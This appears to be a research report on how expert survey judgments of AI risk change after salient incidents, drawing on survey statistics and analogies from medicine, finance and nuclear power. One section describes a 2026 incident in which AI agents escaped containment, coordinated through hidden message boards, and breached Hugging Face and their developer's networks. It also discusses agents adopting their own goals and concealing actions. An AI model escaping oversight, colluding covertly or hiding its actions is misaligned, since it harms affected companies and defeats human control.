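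The 13-year drop in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence between 2022 and 2023 is hard to dismiss as noise. Grace and colleagues found that a gap that large would be very unlikely by chance among respondents who received one version of the question (p = 0.0001). The 2022 survey covered two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues, but respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the extra venues don't explain the drop.

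Membership may still change in less visible ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may attract optimists about the field. This bias would largely cancel out between surveys unless it grew. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the latest survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues that supplied the sample.

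The surveys also can't show why forecasts moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, two public letters on AI safety drew wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have been responding to new capabilities, the publicity, or both.

Question framing affected forecasts more than the passage of time did. In 2023, half the respondents were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their forecast was 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the half asked for the probability by a given year. Both surveys used both versions, so framing doesn't explain the 13-year drop between them. If the 2022 survey had used only the second version and the 2023 survey only the first, forecasts could have fallen by 17 years without anyone changing their mind.

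Even when surveys repeat the same questions, the answers can move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the one for full automation of labour moved 28 years later. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the conclusion would have depended on which one was asked.

The choice of average can also exaggerate or hide a shift. Between 2023 and December 2024, the median probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of answers that are at least 10% rises slightly and passes half. Across three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in December 2024. The median hid an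 earlier change on a related question about extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, staying at 5% from 2022 to 2023 while the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The latest results came out in September 2026, amid heavy coverage of AI incidents, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier. The doubled median therefore can't be a reaction to anything that happened in 2026.

Comparing unrelated surveys is even riskier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the extinction question before the event began. That is 34 points above the 2023 survey of researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added qualification, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed. The two averages don't show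 how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

### How large a change has to be

The MIT panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If the averages from many such panels would form roughly a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The standard error is therefore the width of the interval divided by twice 1.96:

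$$s = \frac{26.4 - 16.9}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

This is an approximation, because the interval is slightly longer above the estimate than below it.

Suppose a second, independent panel has the same standard error. The uncertainty in both estimates affects the difference between them, and because the errors are independent, their squares add:

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

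Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 6.7 points. A second panel would have to answer below 14.8% or above 28.2% for the usual 5% test to distinguish it from the first. The rise to 26% in the opening example is too small to pass that test.

Asking the same panel again is more sensitive. Experts who gave high figures the first time tend to give high figures the second time, so much of the difference between experts drops out when each one's first answer is subtracted from the second. If $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers, and their spread stays the same, then

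$$s_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.7$, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points and the threshold falls to about 3.7, so a rise of 4.5 points would now count as a real change in the answers. But 0.7 is only an assumption, and the threshold depends heavily on it. Repeating the survey in a quiet period would let the organisers estimate the correlation for their own panel.

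A true change equal to the threshold would go undetected about half the time, because random variation is as likely to push the measured change below the threshold as above it. The true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors of the difference to have an 80% chance of detection.

| Comparison | Threshold (points) | True change with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent panels | 6.7 | 9.6 |
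| Same panel, correlation 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Same panel, correlation 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Same panel, correlation 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

These changes have a large effect on the weights. In the three-risk index weighted by probability of catastrophe, dangerous capabilities had a weight of 0.36. Raising its probability by 6.7 points and leaving the other two unchanged would increase the weight to 0.42. A publisher who surveyed a new panel after an incident and found a weight of 0.40 would have little reason to think that expert opinion had changed.

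The thresholds also apply only if the publisher tests one risk. With 24 risks and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about one would appear to have changed even if no opinions had. A standard correction divides the 5% by 24, which raises the threshold to about 10.6 points for independent panels and 5.8 for the same panel with a correlation of 0.7. The publisher can avoid raising the threshold by naming the risk the incident concerns before looking at the new answers.

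## Have AI experts' judgments moved after the incidents of 2026?

Nobody can yet say with figures whether AI experts' judgments moved after the incidents of 2026. Measuring a change would require asking the same experts the same question about risk before and after the incidents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collected a good set of answers in May and June 2026, shortly before the best-known incident. Searches up to early October 2026 found no later round of that panel, so there is nothing to compare those answers with. The other evidence is weaker and consists of forecasts by AI models, public statements, and a study of people who heard a talk. All of this evidence comes from the field of AI, but none of it measures the weights experts give to risk indicators.

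### The July breach and the disclosures that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

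CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, had six days to examine limited records from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate had shared a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own networks.

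Within days of the news, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests, apparently on a smaller scale. By September, other researchers had found roughly 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had left on an obscure German wiki, starting in May. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened its safeguards, then released it in September.

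The breach harmed a company, but CBS News reports no deaths. As evidence about catastrophe, it was closer to a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

The date an incident was disclosed matters more for comparing surveys than the date it happened. Agents were already posting on the German wiki when LEAP's experts answered questions about risk in May and June, but the experts didn't know about it, so their answers don't include any reaction to the 2026 breaches.

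### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. The paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people who predicted very accurately in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Participants give probabilities or quantities, mostly for events that can later be checked, and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

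Because the panel stays mostly the same, the institute can match each person's answers over time. But each monthly survey, or wave, has its own theme, and most questions appear only once. The institute first repeated a question for an update in wave 8.

| Wave | Dates | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | Progress in AI and its effect on society |
| 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Timelines and overall impact, with one question repeated from wave 1 |
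| 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Major risks |
| 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | Benefits |

Wave 10, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises, closed four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It asked about disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, so it couldn't serve as a second measurement of risk even if it had closed later. The other expert surveys are older. The MIT panel finished in November 2025, and the latest AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024.

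### The question LEAP asked twice

The repeated question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Participants divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 covers changes as large as the rise of humans.

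The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

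Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages suggest. About a quarter of participants moved theirs by more than one level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards, and these changes largely cancelled out. The same people answered the same question, so changes in membership or wording can't explain these shifts, but random variation may account for some of them.

An expert could have moved up this scale just by becoming more hopeful about AI in medicine, so a higher level doesn't mean more danger. The result is still useful as a warning about drift, because the panel's average moved before any of the July news. During wave 8, the experts had fresh evidence of faster progress. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR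 published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. A rise in experts' worry between June and the autumn could likewise come from faster progress, with or without a breach.

### The baseline from before the breach

Wave 9 is the best baseline for judgments before the incidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because the product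 of two medians needn't equal the median of the products.

Asking experts again for their near-term figures may reveal more than asking again for their long-term ones. An expert who learned from the breach that trouble was closer than they had thought might raise their figure for 2031 a lot but barely change their figure for 2050.

The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts answered under two scenarios: one where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and one where it rapidly matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row of the table, which has no assumption about progress, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

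| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking separately about slow and rapid progress would help explain any later change. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities and that an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance. With the 2050 figures, the overall risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Now suppose the expert's estimate rises to 3% after the breach. They may now give rapid progress a 50% chance, since 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%. Or they may still give it a 25% chance but now put the risk under rapid progress at 9% instead of 5%, since 0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1% = 3%.

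The two explanations would affect an index differently. If experts only expect faster progress, most AI risks could rise together and their relative weights might not change. If they think advanced agents are harder to control than they had assumed, loss of control may deserve more weight. The overall figure is the same in both cases, so a publisher would need experts' answers for each scenario and the probabilities they assign to the scenarios. LEAP's early waves didn't collect those probabilities directly. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid-progress scenario, which is a forecast of a vote, not the scenario's probability.

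Wave 9 also includes some questions that can serve as comparisons. The median expert expected about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as today. The July breach gave little reason to revise that forecast. If a repeat of wave 9 showed that number rising along with the figures for AI harm, part of both increases would seem to reflect general pessimism.

The closest thing to a weight in LEAP is a ratio that Forecasting Research Institute calculated by dividing each participant's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Like a weight, this ratio is relative, so it wouldn't change if an expert raised both probabilities by the same proportion. But it compares AI with dangers such as pandemics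 and nuclear war, while an index of AI risks needs weights for risks such as loss of control and misuse relative to each other. The wave 9 questions don't separate those risks. The harm question covers any cause, including transport accidents and the two causes forecasters mentioned most often, errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Even a perfect repeat would therefore show whether experts had become more worried about AI in general, but it would provide little evidence about the weights within an AI index.

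A repeat survey in the autumn would record the combined effect of the breach and other events, unless the organisers asked specifically about each one. On 12 June, two days after wave 9 closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The new models and the other laboratories' disclosures came later in the summer.

### Forecasts from AI models after the breach

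The same institute has published risk forecasts from after the breach, but AI models made them. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The experts in wave 9 had forecast 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

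This threefold difference doesn't show that the risk by 2050 rose over the summer, because the two figures come from different forecasters answering similar but not identical questions. The models' forecasts also vary widely. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 forecast 1.5%, below the experts' figure from before the breach, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 7.5%. These two forecasts, made on the same day, differ by more than the models' median differs from the experts' figure.

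AIRO may eventually produce a before-and-after series, since the institute updates it regularly. However, the median could change just because the set of models changes. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capability, so newer models will replace older ones. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two, so for the median to be 6%, the higher of these two must be at least 6%. If a new model that forecasts 8% replaced Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% would become one of the middle two, and the median would rise to at least 6.75% even if no model had changed its forecast and nothing had happened in the world.

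### What experts have said since July

Many specialists have reacted publicly, and most sound alarmed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the breach was clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such agents safely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research called it "a great warning shot". An Anthropic scientist wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

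That last statement at least contains a number, but the article gives no earlier number from the same person. The number isn't comparable with LEAP's 2% by 2050, because it is one worried scientist's opinion and LEAP's figure is the median of a large panel. Journalists also have good reason to quote people with strong views, so a specialist who found the breach roughly what they had expected is unlikely to appear in such an article.

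The nearest thing to a reported change of mind comes from The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI researchers, company executives, campaigners and journalists. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the leader of one AI laboratory said the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his concern that the laboratories would lose control. He is well placed to judge, and this is the relevant risk, but the statement relies on his recollection of his own earlier view. Pariser doesn't name him because much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so readers can't check the statement against what he said in the spring. The leader also gave no figure, and his concern about other AI risks may have grown just as much, in which case his weights would be the same.

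Pariser also found that people were thinking more about cybersecurity and swarms of agents than they had the year before. This finding describes salience, which may change experts' lists of top concerns without changing how severe they judge a risk to be.

During the summer, more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatures show support for a policy, but people might have signed because they had become more afraid, or because they had held this view for years and now thought politicians would listen.

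The most authoritative response so far is a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions researchers had long feared came together in a real system in the summer of 2026: the agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, they were capable enough to act on it, and their surroundings let them do so.

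The panel interprets the breach in two ways, which would affect an index differently. The simpler interpretation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. This suggests a worse value on the safeguards indicator for any developer with the same failings. The more serious interpretation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Because developers train their agents in broadly similar ways, this would be a reason to reconsider the risk for all of them, and perhaps the weight given to loss of control relative to other risks.

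The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't turn either reading into a probability or a weight. It declines to predict severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. This was its first thematic brief, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. A joint text also can't show whether the 40 members changed their views together, or whether some had believed all of this before July and others still doubt it. An index publisher could use the brief to choose questions for an expert panel, but would still need the panel's answers.

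### A talk at Harvard, before and after

One 2026 study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same people the same risk question twice, but before and after a talk rather than an incident. The talk took place at Harvard on the evening of 11 March, four months before the breach. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

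Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The shifts were smaller among people who already knew the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
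| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The more familiar people had not started with noticeably higher estimates, so having less room to rise doesn't explain why they moved less. The pattern across the whole audience is statistically strong, but the result for experts is not. Only two of the ten experts moved, both of them down, and if each direction is equally likely, that would happen one time in four.

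The answer format also distorted small changes. People chose from seven ranges, so someone who went from 45% to 55% counted as unchanged, while someone who went from 59% to 61% counted as moving 20 points. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone the talk had just persuaded might decide afterward that they had known little before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

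The experts were self-identified and had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming thesis. Everyone answered the second survey at the event, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The audience also judged only one AI risk, so their answers don't show how they would weigh it against others.

Even with a larger group of real experts, the study would be a poor guide to the effect of an incident. A talk consists mostly of arguments, which people who have followed the debate for years have probably already heard. The July breach, in which 700 agents attacked a company, was news to experts as well as newcomers, so it might give specialists good reason to change their minds even if a talk wouldn't.

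## How do experts in other fields react to salient events?

There are no before-and-after figures for AI experts, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Researchers have studied how physicians, company managers, investors and nuclear specialists responded to salient events. Most of this evidence concerns decisions that professionals made in their own work. Specialists answered a questionnaire of the kind that could supply weights in only two cases.

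### Why memorable events seem frequent

The usual explanation for overreacting to news is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, pointed out that this habit often works, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. The habit misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes an example easy to recall.

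In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with K come to mind much more easily than words with K in the middle. In another version of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

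A second experiment more closely resembles the effect of news coverage. Participants heard 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. If well-known incidents affect judgment in the same way, a panel comparing two AI risks could overrate the one with the more famous incident, even if the other has caused more incidents.

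The bias is sometimes small. In a third experiment, participants heard pairs of character traits between one and four times and then estimated how often each pair had occurred. Their estimates were generally accurate, with a slight bias towards pairs that naturally go together, such as selfish and greedy.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and the questions had right answers. For one-off events, Tversky and Kahneman gave examples instead of data. They suggested that people who see an overturned car by the road think accidents are more likely for a while. They also saw no reason to think that stockbrokers or political analysts would be less prone to such errors.

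### Reactions that rise and fade

*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) offers a large test of that suggestion. It examines how often emergency physicians tested for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, when patients were short of breath. The data cover 416,720 visits to 7,370 physicians at 104 US hospitals for military veterans. One patient's clot is almost no evidence about the next patient, so a recent diagnosis should do little by itself to change whom a physician tests.

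Ly compared each physician's testing before and after such a diagnosis, adjusting for risk factors such as a rapid pulse or recent surgery. Physicians tested 9% of these patients on average. In the ten days after a diagnosis, the rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15%.

Ly also ran two checks that resemble comparison questions a panel's organisers could ask. Ly found no significant change in clot testing after physicians diagnosed a collapsed lung, or in thyroid tests or hand X-rays after they diagnosed a clot. The physicians seem to have reacted to the specific disease they had just seen rather than become more cautious in general.

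It is less clear how long the reaction lasted. Ly found no significant increase in the next 50 days, but the intervals for those later periods all include a rise as large as the first. Over the whole 60 days after a diagnosis, testing averaged 0.87 points more than in the 60 days before. If the rise had lasted only ten days and patients arrived at an even rate, the average would be about 0.23 points (1.4 divided by 6), so some of the increase may have lasted longer. However, the 1.4-point rise is measured against only the last ten days before the diagnosis, and this difference in baselines could explain part of the gap.

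Company managers reacted to nearby hurricanes for well over a year. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, examined 15 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1989 and 2008 and each caused more than $5 billion in damage. They compared the cash holdings of firms headquartered just outside the disaster zone with those of firms farther away. Firms hold cash partly as a buffer against sudden losses, so a rise in cash is an indirect sign that managers see more danger.

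The spared firms' cash rose by up to 1.2% of total assets, or about $15 million per firm, and peaked two quarters after the hurricane. The difference then shrank and was indistinguishable from zero within two years. These firms also became more likely to mention hurricanes as a risk in their regulatory filings, and this effect disappeared over a similar period.

The reaction weakened with repetition. The second time a firm was next to a disaster zone, its increase in cash was about 10% smaller than the first time, and from the third time on its cash did not increase. If AI experts behave similarly, the first widely reported escape could change their answers more than the third, even if the third did more harm.

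Professional investors show a related pattern. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers based in a disaster region held less stock in companies there than distant managers did. The gap narrowed with time and distance from the disaster. They attribute the gap to salience rather than to nearby managers having better information.

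Hurricanes also affected how mutual funds voted on environmental proposals, according to *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025), which analysed 357,649 votes at US companies between 2006 and 2020. Right after a hurricane hit the area where a fund had its headquarters, the fund was more likely to support such proposals, even at companies the hurricane hadn't touched. These votes are more like priorities than estimates of risk.

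### Were they wrong to react?

A change in behaviour after a salient event isn't necessarily a mistake. Ly couldn't determine whether physicians tested too much after a diagnosis or had tested too little before it. A physician who had been missing clots would be right to test more.

The hurricane study has a stronger case for calling the reaction an error, because the underlying risk can be checked. The frequency of hurricanes striking the US mainland has shown no clear trend since 1850, and in the period studied, one strike did not make another more likely. Dessaint and Matray estimated that a hurricane costs an affected firm $14 million on average and that the neighbouring firms had about a 6% chance of being hit. The expected loss was therefore about $0.8 million:

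$$0.06 \times 14 = 0.84$$

They compare this with the $15 million of extra cash and conclude that managers greatly overestimated the danger. The comparison probably exaggerates the error. An expected loss indicates what a firm should pay for insurance, but a firm that insures itself needs the full $14 million on hand if a storm comes, and it keeps the cash if none does. Holding the extra cash cost the firm whatever it could have earned by using the money differently.

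The timing is better evidence of a mistake. Managers who had learned of a real danger would have kept most of the extra cash for many years, because even an exposed firm usually goes a year without a hurricane, so a quiet year is little reason to hold less cash. Instead, they ran the extra cash down within two years, though the risk had not changed.

The rest of the results don't fit the alternative explanation that local economic disruption led firms to save for a while. Disruption should have had the same effect after a third hurricane as after a first. US firms in earthquake zones also built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have disrupted business near their headquarters.

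The managers may also have held the wrong amount of cash before the hurricane. In the theory that Dessaint and Matray test, people underrate a risk when nothing brings it to mind and overrate it when something does. By the same reasoning, a panel whose weights jumped after an incident and then drifted back could have been wrong both before the incident and just after it. The return to the old weights would show that the reaction was temporary, but it wouldn't show that the old weights were right.

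### Panels questioned before and after a disaster

A manager or physician deciding alone may react differently from a group whose members compare their reasons. Dessaint and Matray found that large firms built up less cash, and they attribute this partly to collective decision-making, which they measured by counting the word "committee" in company filings. But large firms also borrow more easily and depend less on local markets, so this is weak evidence that committees overreact less.

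Nuclear energy provides a more direct comparison. For *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (2012), Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues surveyed 30 American and 30 European specialists in the summer and autumn of 2010. They mainly asked what different types of reactor would cost to build in 2030, and each expert spent two to five hours answering. In April 2011, weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, 18 of the experts met in Venice. Anadón and colleagues report that the meeting opened with a discussion of the accident. The experts could see all the answers from the first survey and revise their own.

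*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) reports that after a panel discussed the worst nuclear accident in a generation, "only a few experts made marginal changes to their estimates". The paper counts 17 participants instead of 18.

The result offers only limited reassurance for an index of AI risk. An accident is stronger evidence about safety than about construction costs, although stricter rules after an accident can make reactors more expensive. The experts also discussed their existing answers in front of colleagues, which may have encouraged them to stand by those answers. Fewer than a third of the original panel attended. The 2010 survey had also asked about the probability and impact of events that might help or hinder nuclear power, and a change in those answers would be better evidence of a reaction to Fukushima.

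In a policy brief, Anadón and colleagues wrote that the Fukushima accident showed the need to prepare better for events beyond those that reactors are designed to withstand, to strengthen emergency response and to manage spent fuel more safely. They still expected nuclear power to grow in its most important markets. They wrote this after the accident, so it doesn't show on its own that anyone had changed their mind.

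The choice of experts had a far larger effect on the cost estimates than the accident did. Díaz Anadón and colleagues combined the answers from three nuclear surveys and adjusted for differences between them. Compared with academics, experts from industry expected costs to be 32% higher, and experts from public institutions expected them to be 14% higher. Replacing several academics with people from industry could therefore have raised the average even without an accident.

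The World Economic Forum's Global Risks reports resemble an index more closely, because respondents judge many risks side by side. Each year the Forum surveys several hundred people from companies, governments, universities and civil society. The survey for the 2015 report took place during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and respondents ranked infectious disease second by impact. In the next year's report, it was no longer in the top five.

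Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report of January 2020, which used answers from the autumn of 2019, before doctors had identified COVID-19. They weren't among the top ten risks by likelihood. In the 2021 report they ranked first by impact and fourth by likelihood. They then fell to sixth in the 2022 report and out of the top ten in 2023.

The fall is harder to interpret than the rise. The 2020 and 2021 reports used separate ratings of likelihood and impact, but for the 2022 report the Forum asked respondents to name the most severe risks of the next ten years. The list of risks and the group of respondents also changed over time. A risk can also fall in rank because others rise. By the 2023 report, war in Ukraine and rising prices were also candidates for the top places, so infectious disease could have dropped even if respondents feared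 it as much as before.

It isn't clear that respondents overreacted in 2020. By that autumn, the pandemic had killed more than a million people and shut down much of the world economy, so anyone who had given infectious disease a low impact rating had good reason to raise it. The earlier ranking of tenth may well have been the worse judgment. The fall after Ebola looks more like fading attention, because the end of one epidemic is poor evidence that the next will do less harm, but that effect can't be separated from turnover among the respondents.

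### When a near miss reassures

People can also make the opposite error and take a near miss as proof of safety. In experiments published in 2008, the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager in charge of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the manager whose mission narrowly escaped failure much as they judged the one whose mission succeeded.

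Dillon and Tinsley then had people decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm threatened to damage it. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on than those without that history. Both groups knew the odds of damage, so the earlier escapes made the same odds feel less dangerous. The experiments measured immediate choices and don't show how long the effect would last.

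The spared firms in the hurricane study also had a near miss, yet their managers became more cautious. Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague may explain the difference. They suggest that a near miss reassures people who see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but alarms people who see it as one that almost happened. A manager whose neighbours have just lost their buildings is likely to see it the second way. In the Mars rover case, people had no such example of what failure would look like.

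An escape by AI agents can be read both ways. One expert may focus on the containment failure and another on the absence of deaths. If a panel includes both, their reactions could cancel out in the average, as many of the individual changes in the LEAP panel did, but their answers would be further apart.

One incident can also push two judgments by the same person in opposite directions. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study in which the geographer Robert Kates found that recent floods seemed to limit how large a loss people managing land on flood plains thought worth worrying about. These managers had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had seen. After a breach in which one company lost some data, AI experts might similarly decide that breaches are more likely than they had thought but less harmful. An index would then give loss of control a higher value but a lower weight, and the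 composite score might barely change.

### How far these cases resemble a panel

The reactions differ in direction and duration as well as size, and the sizes have no common unit.

| Who reacted, and to what | Direction | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, to diagnosing a clot (Ly) | More testing | 1.4 points on a base of 9% | Clear for 10 days, uncertain afterwards |
| Managers, to a hurricane nearby (Dessaint and Matray) | More cash | Up to 1.2% of assets | Gone within two years |
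| Nuclear experts, to Fukushima (Díaz Anadón and colleagues) | Almost no change in estimates | Marginal changes by a few experts | One meeting, weeks after the accident |
| Global Risks respondents, to COVID-19 | Higher impact rating | From 10th to 1st | 6th a year later, with a new question |
| Participants in near-miss experiments | More willing to take risks | Differs between experiments | Measured only at the time |

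The physicians and managers were making decisions about individual patients or their companies, and the researchers inferred their beliefs from those decisions rather than asking them for probabilities. An expert filling in a questionnaire has more time and often sees other people's reasons, which may soften a first reaction. But an exaggerated answer has no consequences for the expert, whereas hoarding cash does for a manager. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, and applying the physicians' 15% to an index weight would be a mistake.

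The nuclear survey resembles an AI panel in that the same specialists could revise their written answers after a disaster. However, they were estimating costs, and one cost estimate can rise without lowering the others, unlike a weight. The Global Risks survey compares many risks, as an AI panel would, but its questions and respondents changed, so we can't trace how any one person's judgment changed during the pandemic. In none of these cases were the same experts asked, in the same words before and after an incident, how much several risks should count.

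The cases also differ in when the reaction was visible. A survey one month after the event would have missed both the only clear part of the physicians' reaction, which had already ended, and the peak of the managers' reaction, which came five months later.

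## How far should one incident move a weight?

To say that experts overreact to an incident, we need a standard for how much they should react. Probability theory supplies one for weights based on how likely or frequent something is, but it gives much less guidance on weights that express importance. These mathematical rules hold in any field. Their main real application comes from nuclear power, and the AI studies deal with how to count incidents, not how to weight them.

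### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are another way to write a probability. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Let $H$ mean that a risk is high, $L$ that it is low, and $d$ that a particular incident has happened. Bayes' rule is then

$$\frac{P(H\mid d)}{P(L\mid d)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(d\mid H)}{P(d\mid L)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the incident is if the risk is high than if it is low.

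Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, gives a medical example. One patient in 100 has cancer, and an X-ray is positive for 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a positive result moves the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. Most of the American physicians and medical students who tried this problem answered 70% to 80%. They focused on the strength of the evidence and neglected how rare the disease was, and a panel could do the same after a striking incident.

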